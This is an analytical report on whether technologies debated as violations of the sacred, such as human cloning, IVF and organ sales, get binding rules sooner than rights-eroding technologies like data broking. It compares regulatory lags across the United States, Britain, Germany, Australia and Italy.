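# Why technologies that evoke creation taboos are regulated early and technologies that erode rights late

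## What is the claim, and how can early and late regulation be measured?

Governments regulate some new technologies almost at once and others only after decades of use. In 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within months lawmakers in several countries were moving to ban human cloning. Data brokers, which collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, sold personal records for decades before any legislature passed a law aimed at them. One possible explanation is that the two technologies provoke different kinds of objection. Many people saw cloning as a trespass on something sacred, but they saw the trade in personal records, if they noticed it at all, as a threat to their privacy.

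The claim is that technologies that people debate as violations of the sacred get binding rules sooner than technologies that people debate as threats to rights. It fails if the two groups show no difference in timing, or if the difference appears under one way of measuring and vanishes under another. The sorting of cases has to rest on what people argued before the law passed, because anyone who looks back from a quick ban can usually find some sacred value behind it. Some cases seem to count against the claim. The United States regulated in vitro fertilisation (IVF) late, despite objections that it was playing God, and several governments regulated computer databanks early, although the worry there was privacy.

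### What "sacred" means here

A creation taboo is a widely felt prohibition on making or redesigning life, persons or minds. People often voice it as an objection to "playing God". *How do we regulate advanced technologies along social or ethical lines?* (2017) summarises a talk in which the law professor Gary Marchant judged that the public wants animal cloning regulated more because of this unease than because of any fear for safety.

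A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Someone who holds the human body sacred in this sense would be offended by any offer to buy a kidney, however high. Such values extend beyond religion and biology to rights. Many people would not sell their vote at any price, and some feel the same about their privacy. The hypothesis therefore depends on which consideration dominates a debate. That depends on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration, such as safety, dignity or privacy, governs how people judge it.

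Disgust is revulsion at something that seems to contaminate. Moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into a few basic types, traces the intuition of sanctity to disgust. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) restates the theory as holding that the psychology of disgust and contamination underlies the idea that immoral acts can desecrate the body, which people without religion also hold. Disgust is distinct from a sacred value, which is a refusal to bargain, and a person can have either without the other.

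Objections on principle also differ from objections to results, and survey researchers have tried to measure the two separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, asked respondents whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. None of the three statements mentions accuracy, civilian deaths or what an enemy might do. Agreement is close to consequence-insensitive opposition, the stated view that something should be banned whatever its risks and benefits. A respondent could still call a weapon unacceptable because of the civilians it would kill, so the two are not quite the same.

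Rights-eroding technologies, the other group in the comparison, are those whose main harm is the gradual loss of privacy, equal treatment or due process. The word "gradual" matters most in this definition because the pace of the loss directly affects when anyone has grounds to act.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in the life of a technology, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time the bad ones appear, the technology has become part of the economy and of daily life, and controlling it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." His example was the car,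 which engineers could still have changed easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution.

Personal data is an example of the late stage of the dilemma. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe how tracking technologies let large companies collect vast amounts of personal data while people failed to change their habits to keep it private. Norms and institutions then formed around this data collection and became hard to change.

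The dilemma alone doesn't explain why cloning and data broking would be regulated at different times, but the hypothesis offers a reason. People who think it wrong to make a cloned child know enough to object as soon as it becomes possible, or earlier. But objections to profiling usually depend on a victim, a breach or a statistic, which come only after the industry exists. If that is right, a creation taboo lets legislators act, well or badly, while change is still easy, without waiting to learn the technology's effects.

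But the dilemma can be interpreted without appealing to a taboo. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on environmental and safety regulation, finds that industrial countries have managed many technological risks rather well, and that the difficulty varies with the type of risk. Risks imposed by scientific research itself have been easier to manage than those that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or that come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities. Early recombinant DNA work is an example of the easier type, and data broking of the harder. Evidence for the taboo hypothesis therefore has to show an effect beyond this difference in the type of risk.

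The pacing problem is the related complaint that law trails technology in general. In Larry Downes's words, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009), in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, add that legislatures have been slowing down as technology speeds up. They thought the US Congress was unlikely to act promptly on all but "the most urgent or symbolic issues". The exception for symbolic issues allows for the hypothesis, since a cloning ban is clearly symbolic.

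Some scholars dispute that law lags behind technology. Jones (2017), in *Does Technology Drive Law?*, objects that the idea has gone unchecked for decades. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues nearly the opposite, that from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, wonder at new technology has turned to fear and led to hasty legislation. If Dickinson is right about most cases, sacred values aren't needed to explain early regulation, and the late cases are the ones that need explaining.

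A long lag is not necessarily a failure, either. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that with a new technology it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. Gervais (2010), in *The Regulation of Inchoate Technologies*, thinks regulators should hold back from regulating technologies that are still far from settled, because intervention may cut off benefits nobody can yet see. This report uses "early" and "late" only as descriptions.

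### Two lags, and what counts as a rule

The lag from demonstration is the time between the first public proof that a technique works and the first binding rule aimed at it. The lag from wide use is the time between the start of routine or commercial use and that rule, and it is negative if the rule came first.

A technology's first demonstration and its wide use can be decades apart. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found an average adoption lag of 44 years across the countries and technologies they studied. Suppose a technology spreads at that average pace and a legislature regulates it 30 years after its invention. The same law looks late if the lag is measured from demonstration (30 years) but early if it is measured from wide use (minus 14 years).

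This is a problem for the contrast between Dolly and the data brokers. The lag for cloning is measured from a laboratory result. Data broking had no such result, and people naturally date it from the growth of the business. The comparison is therefore between a lag from demonstration and a lag from wide use, and that difference alone may explain part of the gap. The comparison may also understate the gap, because the cloning bans have a negative lag when measured from wide use. Lawmakers banned human cloning when nobody was doing it commercially.

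The end of the interval must be defined as carefully as the start. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or treaty that someone can enforce. A condition on funding is weaker because it binds only those who take the money, not privately financed clinics or companies. A guideline or voluntary moratorium depends on the goodwill of the people it addresses. These weaker measures often come first, sometimes because people hope to head off government regulation. Gervais cites scientists working on recombinant DNA, who decided to regulate themselves for this reason. The lag is short if their guidelines count as regulation, but it may be very long if only a statute counts, and the guidelines may have caused the delay.

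A fair reading of any long lag must also consider what existing law could already do. Dickinson argues against new statutes on the grounds that fraud is still fraud, whatever machine the fraudster uses, and that tort, contract and criminal law apply to a technology from its first day. In some industries, existing law goes further. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) distinguishes a protective approach, under which an inventor must show that a product benefits society before selling it, as with medicines, from a permissive approach that lets products spread without prior examination. A new drug is therefore subject to a binding rule that is older than the drug. Counting only rules *aimed at* a technology keeps the comparison manageable, but it makes fields with strong general law look more neglected than they are.

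### Thirty years or one? The ban on selling kidneys

Organ sales show how much these choices matter. On 23 December 1954, doctors in Boston performed what Shapiro (2004) described for NPR as the first successful long-term transplant of a human organ, a kidney. The Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 1968, a model law for American states, covered organ procurement, but *Ending the organ trade* notes that it did not mention trade in organs. Virginia has had such an act since 1970.

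In 1983, a Virginia physician named H. Barry Jacobs set up a company to buy kidneys from living people, many of them poor and some abroad, and sell the organs to patients. In *Kidney sales proposal in 1983*, the economist Al Roth (2014) published one of the letters in which Jacobs sought hospitals as partners; its bulk-mail stamp suggests he sent many. Walter Sullivan covered the plan in The New York Times on 24 September 1983, in a story that Clark (2014) reposted with Roth's account. American surgeons had performed 5,358 kidney transplants the year before, and more than 10,000 people were waiting for one. Officials of the National Kidney Foundation could see no legal way to stop Jacobs.

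Virginia soon banned the purchase and sale of body parts, in its 1984 session, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Ways to Increase Participation in Organ Donor Programs* (1985) attributes that bill directly to the brokering proposal. The U.S. Congress's *National Organ Transplant Act* (1984) became law on 19 October 1984. It set a fine of up to $50,000 or up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly buys or sells a human organ for transplantation in interstate commerce.

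| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First successful transplant, December 1954 | Virginia's act on organ donation, 1970 | about 15 years |
| First successful transplant, December 1954 | US ban on organ sales, October 1984 | about 30 years |
| Jacobs's plan in the news, September 1983 | US ban on organ sales, October 1984 | about 1 year |
| First successful transplant, December 1954 | British ban on organ sales, July 1989 | about 35 years |
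| London kidney scandal, 1989 | British ban on organ sales, July 1989 | under 7 months |

The American ban on kidney sales came thirty years after the transplant technique and one year after the use that offended people. The lag is negative if measured from wide use of brokered sales, because Congress acted before they had become an established American business. The one-year figure measures how fast legislators react once a taboo comes into play. It is a poor measure of how fast they regulate transplantation itself, which most people never regarded as an outrage.

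The choice of country matters just as much. Britain banned payment for organs on 27 July 1989, after a scandal that year over kidneys bought abroad and transplanted at a private London hospital. *A fair exchange*, which favours compensating donors, calls the speed of the ban surprising. Yet Turkey, where one of the sellers came from, had already outlawed the trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Body Parts Needed for Transplants*. In India, wealthy foreign patients bought an estimated 2,000 or more kidneys a year from 1990, although every major religion condemned the trade, according to *Negative impact of trading in human organs on the development of transplantation*.

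Pakistan is the hardest case for the hypothesis to explain. A transplantation bill reached parliament in the early 1990s, then stayed in committees for a decade while a kidney market developed. *Pakistan Abolishes Kidney Market* attributes the delay mainly to social, cultural and religious reluctance to accept transplantation. Moral unease about a technique can therefore delay its regulation.

Even the American case is hard to classify. The New Republic attributes the 1984 law to "righteous revulsion" at Jacobs's proposal, which would make it a clear example of a sacred value producing a fast ban. But the president of the National Kidney Foundation, as Sullivan quoted him, objected that cash for kidneys would put living people at risk and "make a travesty of informed consent". His objection concerns exploitation and consent, which are much closer to rights than to desecration. An analyst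 who reads the episode his way would classify the law as a rights-based one that arrived within thirteen months.

Other factors also favoured a quick ban. Jacobs had lost his medical licence and served ten months in jail after a mail-fraud conviction, which Roth remarks may have helped to make the plan repugnant. Bills on organ procurement were already before Congress when the story broke. Congress put the ban in a law that was mostly about a task force and a national organ network, and there was no established industry to fight it.

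### Has anyone tested the whole claim?

No published study seems to sort technologies by whether people debated them as sacred violations or as threats to rights, then compare how long each went without a binding rule. If one exists, it is most likely in political scientists' work on "morality policy", the making of laws on matters such as abortion and gambling. Larouche and Yu complain more broadly that legal scholarship offers no sound theory of how law and innovation relate.

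Existing research explains timing by other factors. *Uncertainty, institutions and regulatory responses to emerging technologies* (Asquer and Krachkovskaya, 2020) compares American and European responses to the gene-editing technique CRISPR between 2012 and 2019. In its model, regulators first apply existing rules, then watch the effects and adjust. Their response therefore depends on existing institutions and on uncertainty about where the technology is going, how it will affect the organisations concerned, and which regulatory tools would work. The model does not include sacredness, but a comparison of one biotechnology in two jurisdictions could hardly show whether biotechnologies are regulated sooner than databases.

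A passing remark by Marchant and colleagues bears more directly on the question, and it counts against the hypothesis. Their list of fairly new technologies that still had no meaningful regulatory framework in 2009 includes embryonic stem cell research, assisted reproduction and the genetic screening of embryos, alongside new surveillance technologies and internet privacy. If creation taboos reliably led to early law, the first three should not be on the list. The list is short, gives no dates and reflects mainly American conditions, but the people who compiled it had no stake in this argument.

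## How soon were recombinant DNA and IVF regulated?

Few techniques have attracted more talk of playing God than in vitro fertilisation, yet Marchant and colleagues still counted assisted reproduction among the neglected fields in 2009. Scientists developed recombinant DNA in the same decade as IVF, but American laboratories were working under official guidelines for it within three years. The people who wrote those guidelines were mostly worried about dangerous microbes.

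### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1990

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from different sources, often different species. They insert a chosen gene into a carrier, such as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the carrier into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene too, and it sometimes makes the protein that the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

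Some scientists were alarmed by recombinant DNA before the technique worked. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Mertz gave it up, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues then showed that bacteria would take up and copy recombinant plasmids. They published the result in November 1973, so the lag from demonstration to regulation starts then.

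Biologists raised the question of safety themselves. After a conference in June 1973, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a committee on the risks. In July 1974 the committee, eleven molecular biologists chaired by Berg, published a letter calling for a worldwide pause on two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* (2017) describes these as adding genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying plasmids, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself.

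In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. They agreed that containment should be part of the design of every experiment and that its strictness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, 2020).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in June 1976, only two years and seven months after the demonstration. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of physical and biological containment. Laboratories that took NIH money had to comply, but private companies did not, so the guidelines fell short of a binding rule.

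The first binding rule came from a city council. In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned of incurable diseases and even of a monster. The council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold off on the riskier experiments while a review board of local citizens heard evidence. The board concluded that the work could proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these conditions law in February 1977, three years and three months after recombinant DNA was demonstrated.

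Congress never extended federal controls on recombinant DNA research to private laboratories. Several bills in 1977, the best known from Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers, would have done so, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed. At a New York hearing in 1976, James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had already asked whether regulators were proposing rules over "imaginary dangers" (quoted in Brandt, 2025, *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*).

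The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Susan Wright, a historian whose work Brandt summarises, dates the start of the retreat to soon after Asilomar and describes a shift from "prevention" to "dismantling controls". Even while the strict version applied, not all researchers followed it. Yi notes that researchers in San Francisco broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

Britain required researchers to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA experiments in 1978, but West Germany's Bundestag did not pass a genetic engineering act until 1990. The West German research minister had sought a federal statute from 1978, but the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation resisted fiercely, and the attempt failed in 1980, according to Brandt.

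The lag can also be measured from wide use, dated here to October 1982, when American regulators approved human insulin, the first drug made by recombinant bacteria. By that measure, the lag is negative for the Cambridge ordinance, which came more than five years earlier, and nearly eight years for the German act.

### Safety, sacredness and who decides

The arguments people made at the time don't support the idea that a creation taboo led to the American rules on recombinant DNA. The dates alone might suggest it, because the technique redesigns living things and rules followed almost at once.

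People were debating the morality of redesigning life well before Asilomar. In the late 1950s the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed that future societies might copy outstanding people such as Einstein and Lincoln. Religious critics condemned such interference with creation as hubris. As Brandt shows, Americans were still arguing about the moral limits of human genetic engineering at the start of the 1970s, and Asilomar narrowed the subject to laboratory safety. Shortly before the conference, a Wisconsin man named Kenneth Quade asked Berg in a letter whether scientists might produce human life entirely in the laboratory by 1980. Berg replied that "these matters are not the subject of the conference".

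Several historians have criticised Asilomar for this narrowness, but some of the concerns it left out had little to do with sacredness. Ethan Signer, who taught Mertz at MIT, warned that poor and marginalised people had borne more than their share of human experiments, and that genetic manipulation could expose them to more. He wanted a public discussion of "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". This concern about equal treatment and power would fit equally well in a debate about algorithmic scoring.

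Open appeals to sacredness came after the first rules. In March 1977, a month after the Cambridge ordinance, protesters took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum and chanted "We shall not be cloned". In June 1980, days after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium, the heads of the main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations wrote to warn President Carter about people who would play God. By then the NIH had already loosened its four-year-old guidelines.

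The older fears may still have helped. Brandt finds that they continued to shape how the public saw the new research, and Vellucci's mention of a monster suggests that they had reached Cambridge. Yet the rules deal with air filters, weakened bacteria and classes of experiment. Drafters can turn safety concerns into rules by assigning a level of containment to each kind of work, but they have no similar way to regulate hubris.

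West Germany offers a rough test of whether sacred framing speeds up law. The public there saw recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning and embryo research as a single threat to human nature, and by the 1980s the controversy was far more intense than in Britain, France or the United States. In a 1984 interview that Brandt quotes, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained of industrialising processes "that have always been sacred to humans". Yet Germany passed its statute twelve years after Britain's regulations. One country proves little, and the German scientific establishment strongly opposed legislation, but the delay counts against the hypothesis.

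### IVF in Australia, Britain, the United States and Italy

In IVF, doctors collect eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them with sperm in a dish and place one or more of the embryos in her uterus. They often create more embryos than they transfer. Clinics can freeze the spare ones, give them to other patients or to researchers, or discard them, and that choice caused much of the political controversy over IVF.

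Robert Edwards and his colleagues fertilised human eggs in the laboratory in 1969, but the birth of Louise Brown in England on 25 July 1978 was the first public proof that IVF could produce a baby. Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe opened Bourn Hall, a private IVF clinic near Cambridge, in autumn 1980, which is a reasonable date for the start of commercial use. Counting from 1969 instead of 1978 would add about nine years to each lag measured from demonstration.

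The Australian state of Victoria, home to one of the leading IVF programmes, passed the first comprehensive IVF statute. A committee under the law professor Louis Waller had been studying IVF since 1982. In 1984 newspapers covered the case of two frozen embryos in Melbourne. The Los Angeles couple who had stored them had died in a plane crash, leaving nobody to decide the embryos' fate. The Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act followed that November. It confined IVF to approved hospitals and restricted research on embryos. The Act passed just over six years after IVF was first demonstrated, but its main provisions took effect only in 1988, about ten years after the demonstration.

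In 1982 the British government appointed a committee of inquiry, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in July 1984. In *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, Theodosiou and Johnson (2011) use parliamentary records and private archives to reconstruct what followed. Johnson was one of the scientists who campaigned for embryo research, so the account is partly a participant's.

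Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the first debates that autumn opposed all embryo research. The Earl of Halsbury called it "murder in a moral sense". In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban making or using human embryos except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. It passed its second reading on 15 February 1985 by 238 votes to 66.

Britain did not pass the ban, although for a few months it seemed to fit the hypothesis closely, with a moral objection dominating the debate and a large majority in favour of a ban. Powell's was a private member's bill with little parliamentary time, and opponents used that time up. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had begun to plan a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Officials at the council believed that the health secretary, Norman Fowler, would ask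 for voluntary self-regulation because he was worried about pressure for a moratorium. Self-regulation probably delayed legislation, much as the NIH guidelines had in America.

Scientists used that time to change the argument by stressing preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), which tests an embryo for an inherited disease before transfer to the uterus. In an April 1985 poll, 32 per cent of people supported embryo research, but 51 per cent did when asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. Nearly half of the opponents had changed their minds. Those people did not hold a sacred value in the strict sense, because a large enough benefit persuaded them. But the question mentioned only the benefit, and a question about destroying embryos might have moved people back.

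Powell thought it right to test embryos and exclude abnormal ones, which led the chairman of the Association of Lawyers for the Defence of the Unborn to withdraw support for the bill. In 1990, five days before the decisive vote in the Commons, a team at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first clinical pregnancy after PGD. MPs voted 364 to 193 to permit embryo research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, twelve years and three months after Louise Brown's birth. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) that British embryo research had no legally binding regulation until the Act took effect.

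Parliament did act quickly on one of Warnock's subjects, surrogacy. In January 1985 the British press reported that a woman had been paid to have a baby for another couple, and that July Parliament banned commercial surrogacy agencies. As with Jacobs's kidney business, the payment provoked legislators to act within months, although they took years to regulate the medicine.

In the United States, opponents of embryo research targeted its funding. From 1975 the federal government would pay for IVF research only if an ethics board had reviewed it. The board gave cautious support to embryo research in 1979, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and appointed no successor, so no project could qualify. Congress removed the review requirement in 1993. In 1996 it banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and has renewed the ban every year since.

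None of this touched private clinics. The first federal statute aimed at them came in 1992, after a lag of about fourteen years, and does little more than require them to report their success rates. Some states acted on their own, and Louisiana declared in 1986 that an IVF embryo is a "juridical person" that nobody may intentionally destroy. But the country as a whole still has "comparatively little mandatory regulation" of reproductive technology (Suter and Cahn 2022, *Regulating Technology as We Rewrite Nature*) and relies on professional societies to recommend standards.

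The funding restrictions may even have left IVF clinics freer. The NIH could discipline recombinant DNA laboratories because it funded them. When a government refuses to fund IVF research to protect embryos, it gives up that means of control over the clinics that handle them every day.

The Italian parliament did not pass an IVF statute until Law 40 of February 2004, more than twenty-five years after the first IVF birth. A ministerial circular of 1985 limited what public hospitals could offer, but private clinics were largely unregulated. One of them helped a woman in her sixties have a baby in 1994. Law 40 was among the strictest IVF laws in Europe. It barred doctors from creating more than three embryos at a time, required them to transfer all the embryos together, and banned donated eggs and sperm and research on embryos. The Constitutional Court has since struck down much of it.

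Religious objections to IVF were common in Italy during those twenty-five years. They plainly shaped the content of the law, but it is hard to argue that they hastened it, and they may have delayed it. Regulating a practice also means accepting it, so a legislator who thinks IVF is wrong has some reason to reject a bill that permits it under licence. Pakistan may have been slow to pass its transplant law for a similar reason.

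### How Warnock arrived at fourteen days

Under the 1990 Act, it is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner. The streak is a groove that forms around day fourteen, establishes the embryo's symmetry and marks the start of its division into the layers that become different organs.

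The committee considered the views of about 300 experts and organisations and 695 submissions from the public. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, describes two opposing camps, one holding that human life deserves full protection from fertilisation and the other wanting research to continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive. A ban would have sacrificed the medical benefits and left doctors practising IVF without research to support it. Unlimited permission would have outraged everyone who regarded an embryo as a person. The obvious compromise was to allow research up to a certain day, which the committee then had to choose.

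The committee considered day five, when implantation in the uterus begins, and day eleven, when it ends. Anne McLaren, the committee's developmental biologist, proposed day fourteen because the primitive streak appears around then. Until about that point, an embryo can split into twins or merge with another embryo, so the number of individuals it will become isn't settled. McLaren said that if she had to pick the stage when she began being herself, it would be this one.

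Warnock also wanted a rule that people could check, and argued that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted by BioEdge in *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*). The committee declined to say when life begins. According to *The beginning of becoming a human* (2024), it held that answers to that question mix factual and moral judgements, and it asked instead how late destroying an embryo could be justified.

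The American ethics board proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, before the British did, but tied it to the end of implantation, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* (2018). The two bodies chose the same limit for different biological reasons, which suggests that convenience played a part.

Three members of Warnock's committee rejected embryo research entirely and dissented. Outside the committee, people on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since nothing of obvious moral importance separates a thirteen-day-old embryo from a fifteen-day-old one. They also complained that nobody could decide how much protection an embryo deserves without first deciding what it is. Cavaliere answers that the committee's task was to find rules that people with incompatible views could live under, and that the limit is valuable because it is a compromise.

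The rule is hard to classify because the statute treats the embryo as special, yet permits scientists to destroy embryos for a sufficiently useful purpose. A person who considers embryos sacred would not accept that. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* (2024) observes that the restrictions are meant to express respect for embryos in general rather than to protect individual embryos. Warnock herself later thought "non-frivolously" was a better description than "respect" of how scientists must treat embryos.

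The limit also restricted scientists very little when Parliament adopted it in 1990, because nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in a dish for anything like two weeks. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the rule may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". What happened in 2016 supports her suggestion. Two teams kept embryos alive for twelve to thirteen days, and calls to move the limit began almost immediately.

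Those calls now have official backing. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days for Dutch law. In Britain the HFEA, which licenses clinics and embryo research under the 1990 Act, has also recommended 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, proposed a maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond day fourteen would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of their licence. The extra time would let them study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes.

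Smajdor objects that the promised benefits are speculative and that the scientists who promise them stand to gain most. According to the HFEA, others accept the present law but want more research on the first fourteen days before the limit is extended. The limit is still fourteen days, and only Parliament can change it.

Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that imitate early human embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that this newer technique falls outside the existing British framework, including the Act. It is covered only by a voluntary code from 2024. If creation taboos prompt early regulation, one would expect faster action on these structures.

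### The dates side by side

In the table, lags from demonstration start in November 1973 for recombinant DNA and July 1978 for IVF. Lags from wide use start in October 1982 for recombinant DNA, when recombinant insulin was approved, and in autumn 1980 for IVF, when Bourn Hall opened. All figures are approximate.

| Technique and place | First rule | Lag from demonstration | Lag from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
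| Recombinant DNA, United States | NIH guidelines, 1976 (funded laboratories only) | 2½ years | −6 years |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts | City ordinance, 1977 | 3 years | −5½ years |
| Recombinant DNA, Britain | Notification regulations, 1978 | 5 years | −4 years |
| Recombinant DNA, West Germany | Genetic engineering act, 1990 | 16½ years | 8 years |
| IVF, Victoria | Infertility act, 1984 | 6 years | 4 years |
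| IVF, Britain | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, 1990 | 12 years | 10 years |
| IVF, United States | Federal reporting law, 1992 | 14 years | 12 years |
| IVF, Italy | Law 40, 2004 | 25½ years | 23 years |

Recombinant DNA and IVF both interfere with the making of life, but IVF, which people debated in more sacred terms, generally took longer to regulate. America and Britain quickly made rules for recombinant DNA, with little sacred framing in the debate. Legislators discussed IVF as a question about the beginning of human life, and comparable law took between six and 25 years. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which compares sacred framing with rights framing, because the recombinant DNA debate was chiefly about safety. But it does mean that recombinant DNA isn't evidence for a creation taboo merely because it involved engineering life and drew an early response.

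The time taken to regulate also varied widely within each technique. Germany took longer over recombinant DNA than Victoria, Britain or the United States took over IVF. A moral objection present in all four IVF histories cannot by itself explain why one legislature took six years and another twenty-five. The techniques also differ in their lag from wide use. Cambridge and Britain regulated recombinant DNA before it had produced any medicine, but every legislature that took up IVF did so when clinics already had patients, some of whom had children.

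## How soon were human cloning and embryo gene editing regulated?

Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being, yet many countries have laws against it. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants inherit. It has produced three known children, and Germany made it a crime 28 years before the first two were born. Both techniques provoke the creation taboo about as strongly as anything can, so if sacred framing speeds up law anywhere, it should do so for them.

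### Nine days after Dolly

To clone a mammal by nuclear transfer, scientists replace the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a body cell, which holds almost all of the donor's DNA. They then prompt the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. If an embryo forms, they can transfer it to a surrogate, who may give birth to a genetic copy of the donor. Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh made Dolly this way from an adult ewe's cell.

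Scientists can also take the embryo apart after a few days to collect stem cells, hoping to grow tissue that the donor's immune system will accept. Knowles (2000) stresses in *Science Policy and the Law* that cloning to produce a birth (reproductive cloning) and cloning to produce stem cells (research cloning) create an embryo by the same steps and differ only in purpose.

Newspapers broke the cloning story on 23 February 1997. The next day President Bill Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a report within ninety days, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). Later that week, Senator Christopher Bond introduced a bill to permanently bar federal funding for human cloning, as BioCentury reported in *Drawing the line at humans* (1997). On 4 March, nine days after the news, Clinton barred the funding himself. Earlier restrictions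 on embryo research did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not apply to every federal agency, according to his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997).

Clinton justified his 1997 ban on federal funding for human cloning in openly religious language. In *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*, Clinton (1997) said that every human life is "born of a miracle that reaches beyond laboratory science", and he worried about people "trying to play God". State politicians used similar language. A New York legislator who wanted to imprison cloners for seven years objected to "a cottage industry in the God business", according to MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly,…*. That year the bioethicist Leon Kass defended repugnance itself as a reason for a ban.

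So the sacred framing came first and the official response followed at once, as the hypothesis predicts. But the order interrupted nobody's work. Clinton told reporters that, as far as he knew, no government-funded laboratory was trying to clone a person, and that the biotechnology companies his staff had called seemed glad to join a voluntary moratorium. Harold Varmus, the director of the NIH, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research* that the president wanted to reassure the public and give the commission time to think. The order also applied only to government funding.

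Knowles regards the usual order of events as backwards, with scientists working for years out of public view before announcing a result, the public reacting, legislators responding, and careful ethical debate coming last. Bills to ban cloning were before Congress while the president's ethics commission was still deliberating. Although the president had spoken of miracles, the commission objected chiefly to the danger to the child. Its June 1997 report called any attempt to clone a child unacceptable for the time being and asked for a federal ban with an expiry date.

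### Which of the responses were binding?

California passed the first American statute, a five-year moratorium, in October 1997, seven months after the news from Scotland. In November the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a declaration that called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity and said that countries should not permit it. The declaration was not binding, but it had some influence. For example, the medical council of Antigua and Barbuda cites it in its code of ethics (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020, *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*).

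The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in January 1998. The treaty was a protocol to the council's convention on biomedicine, and it took effect in March 2001, once enough states had ratified it.

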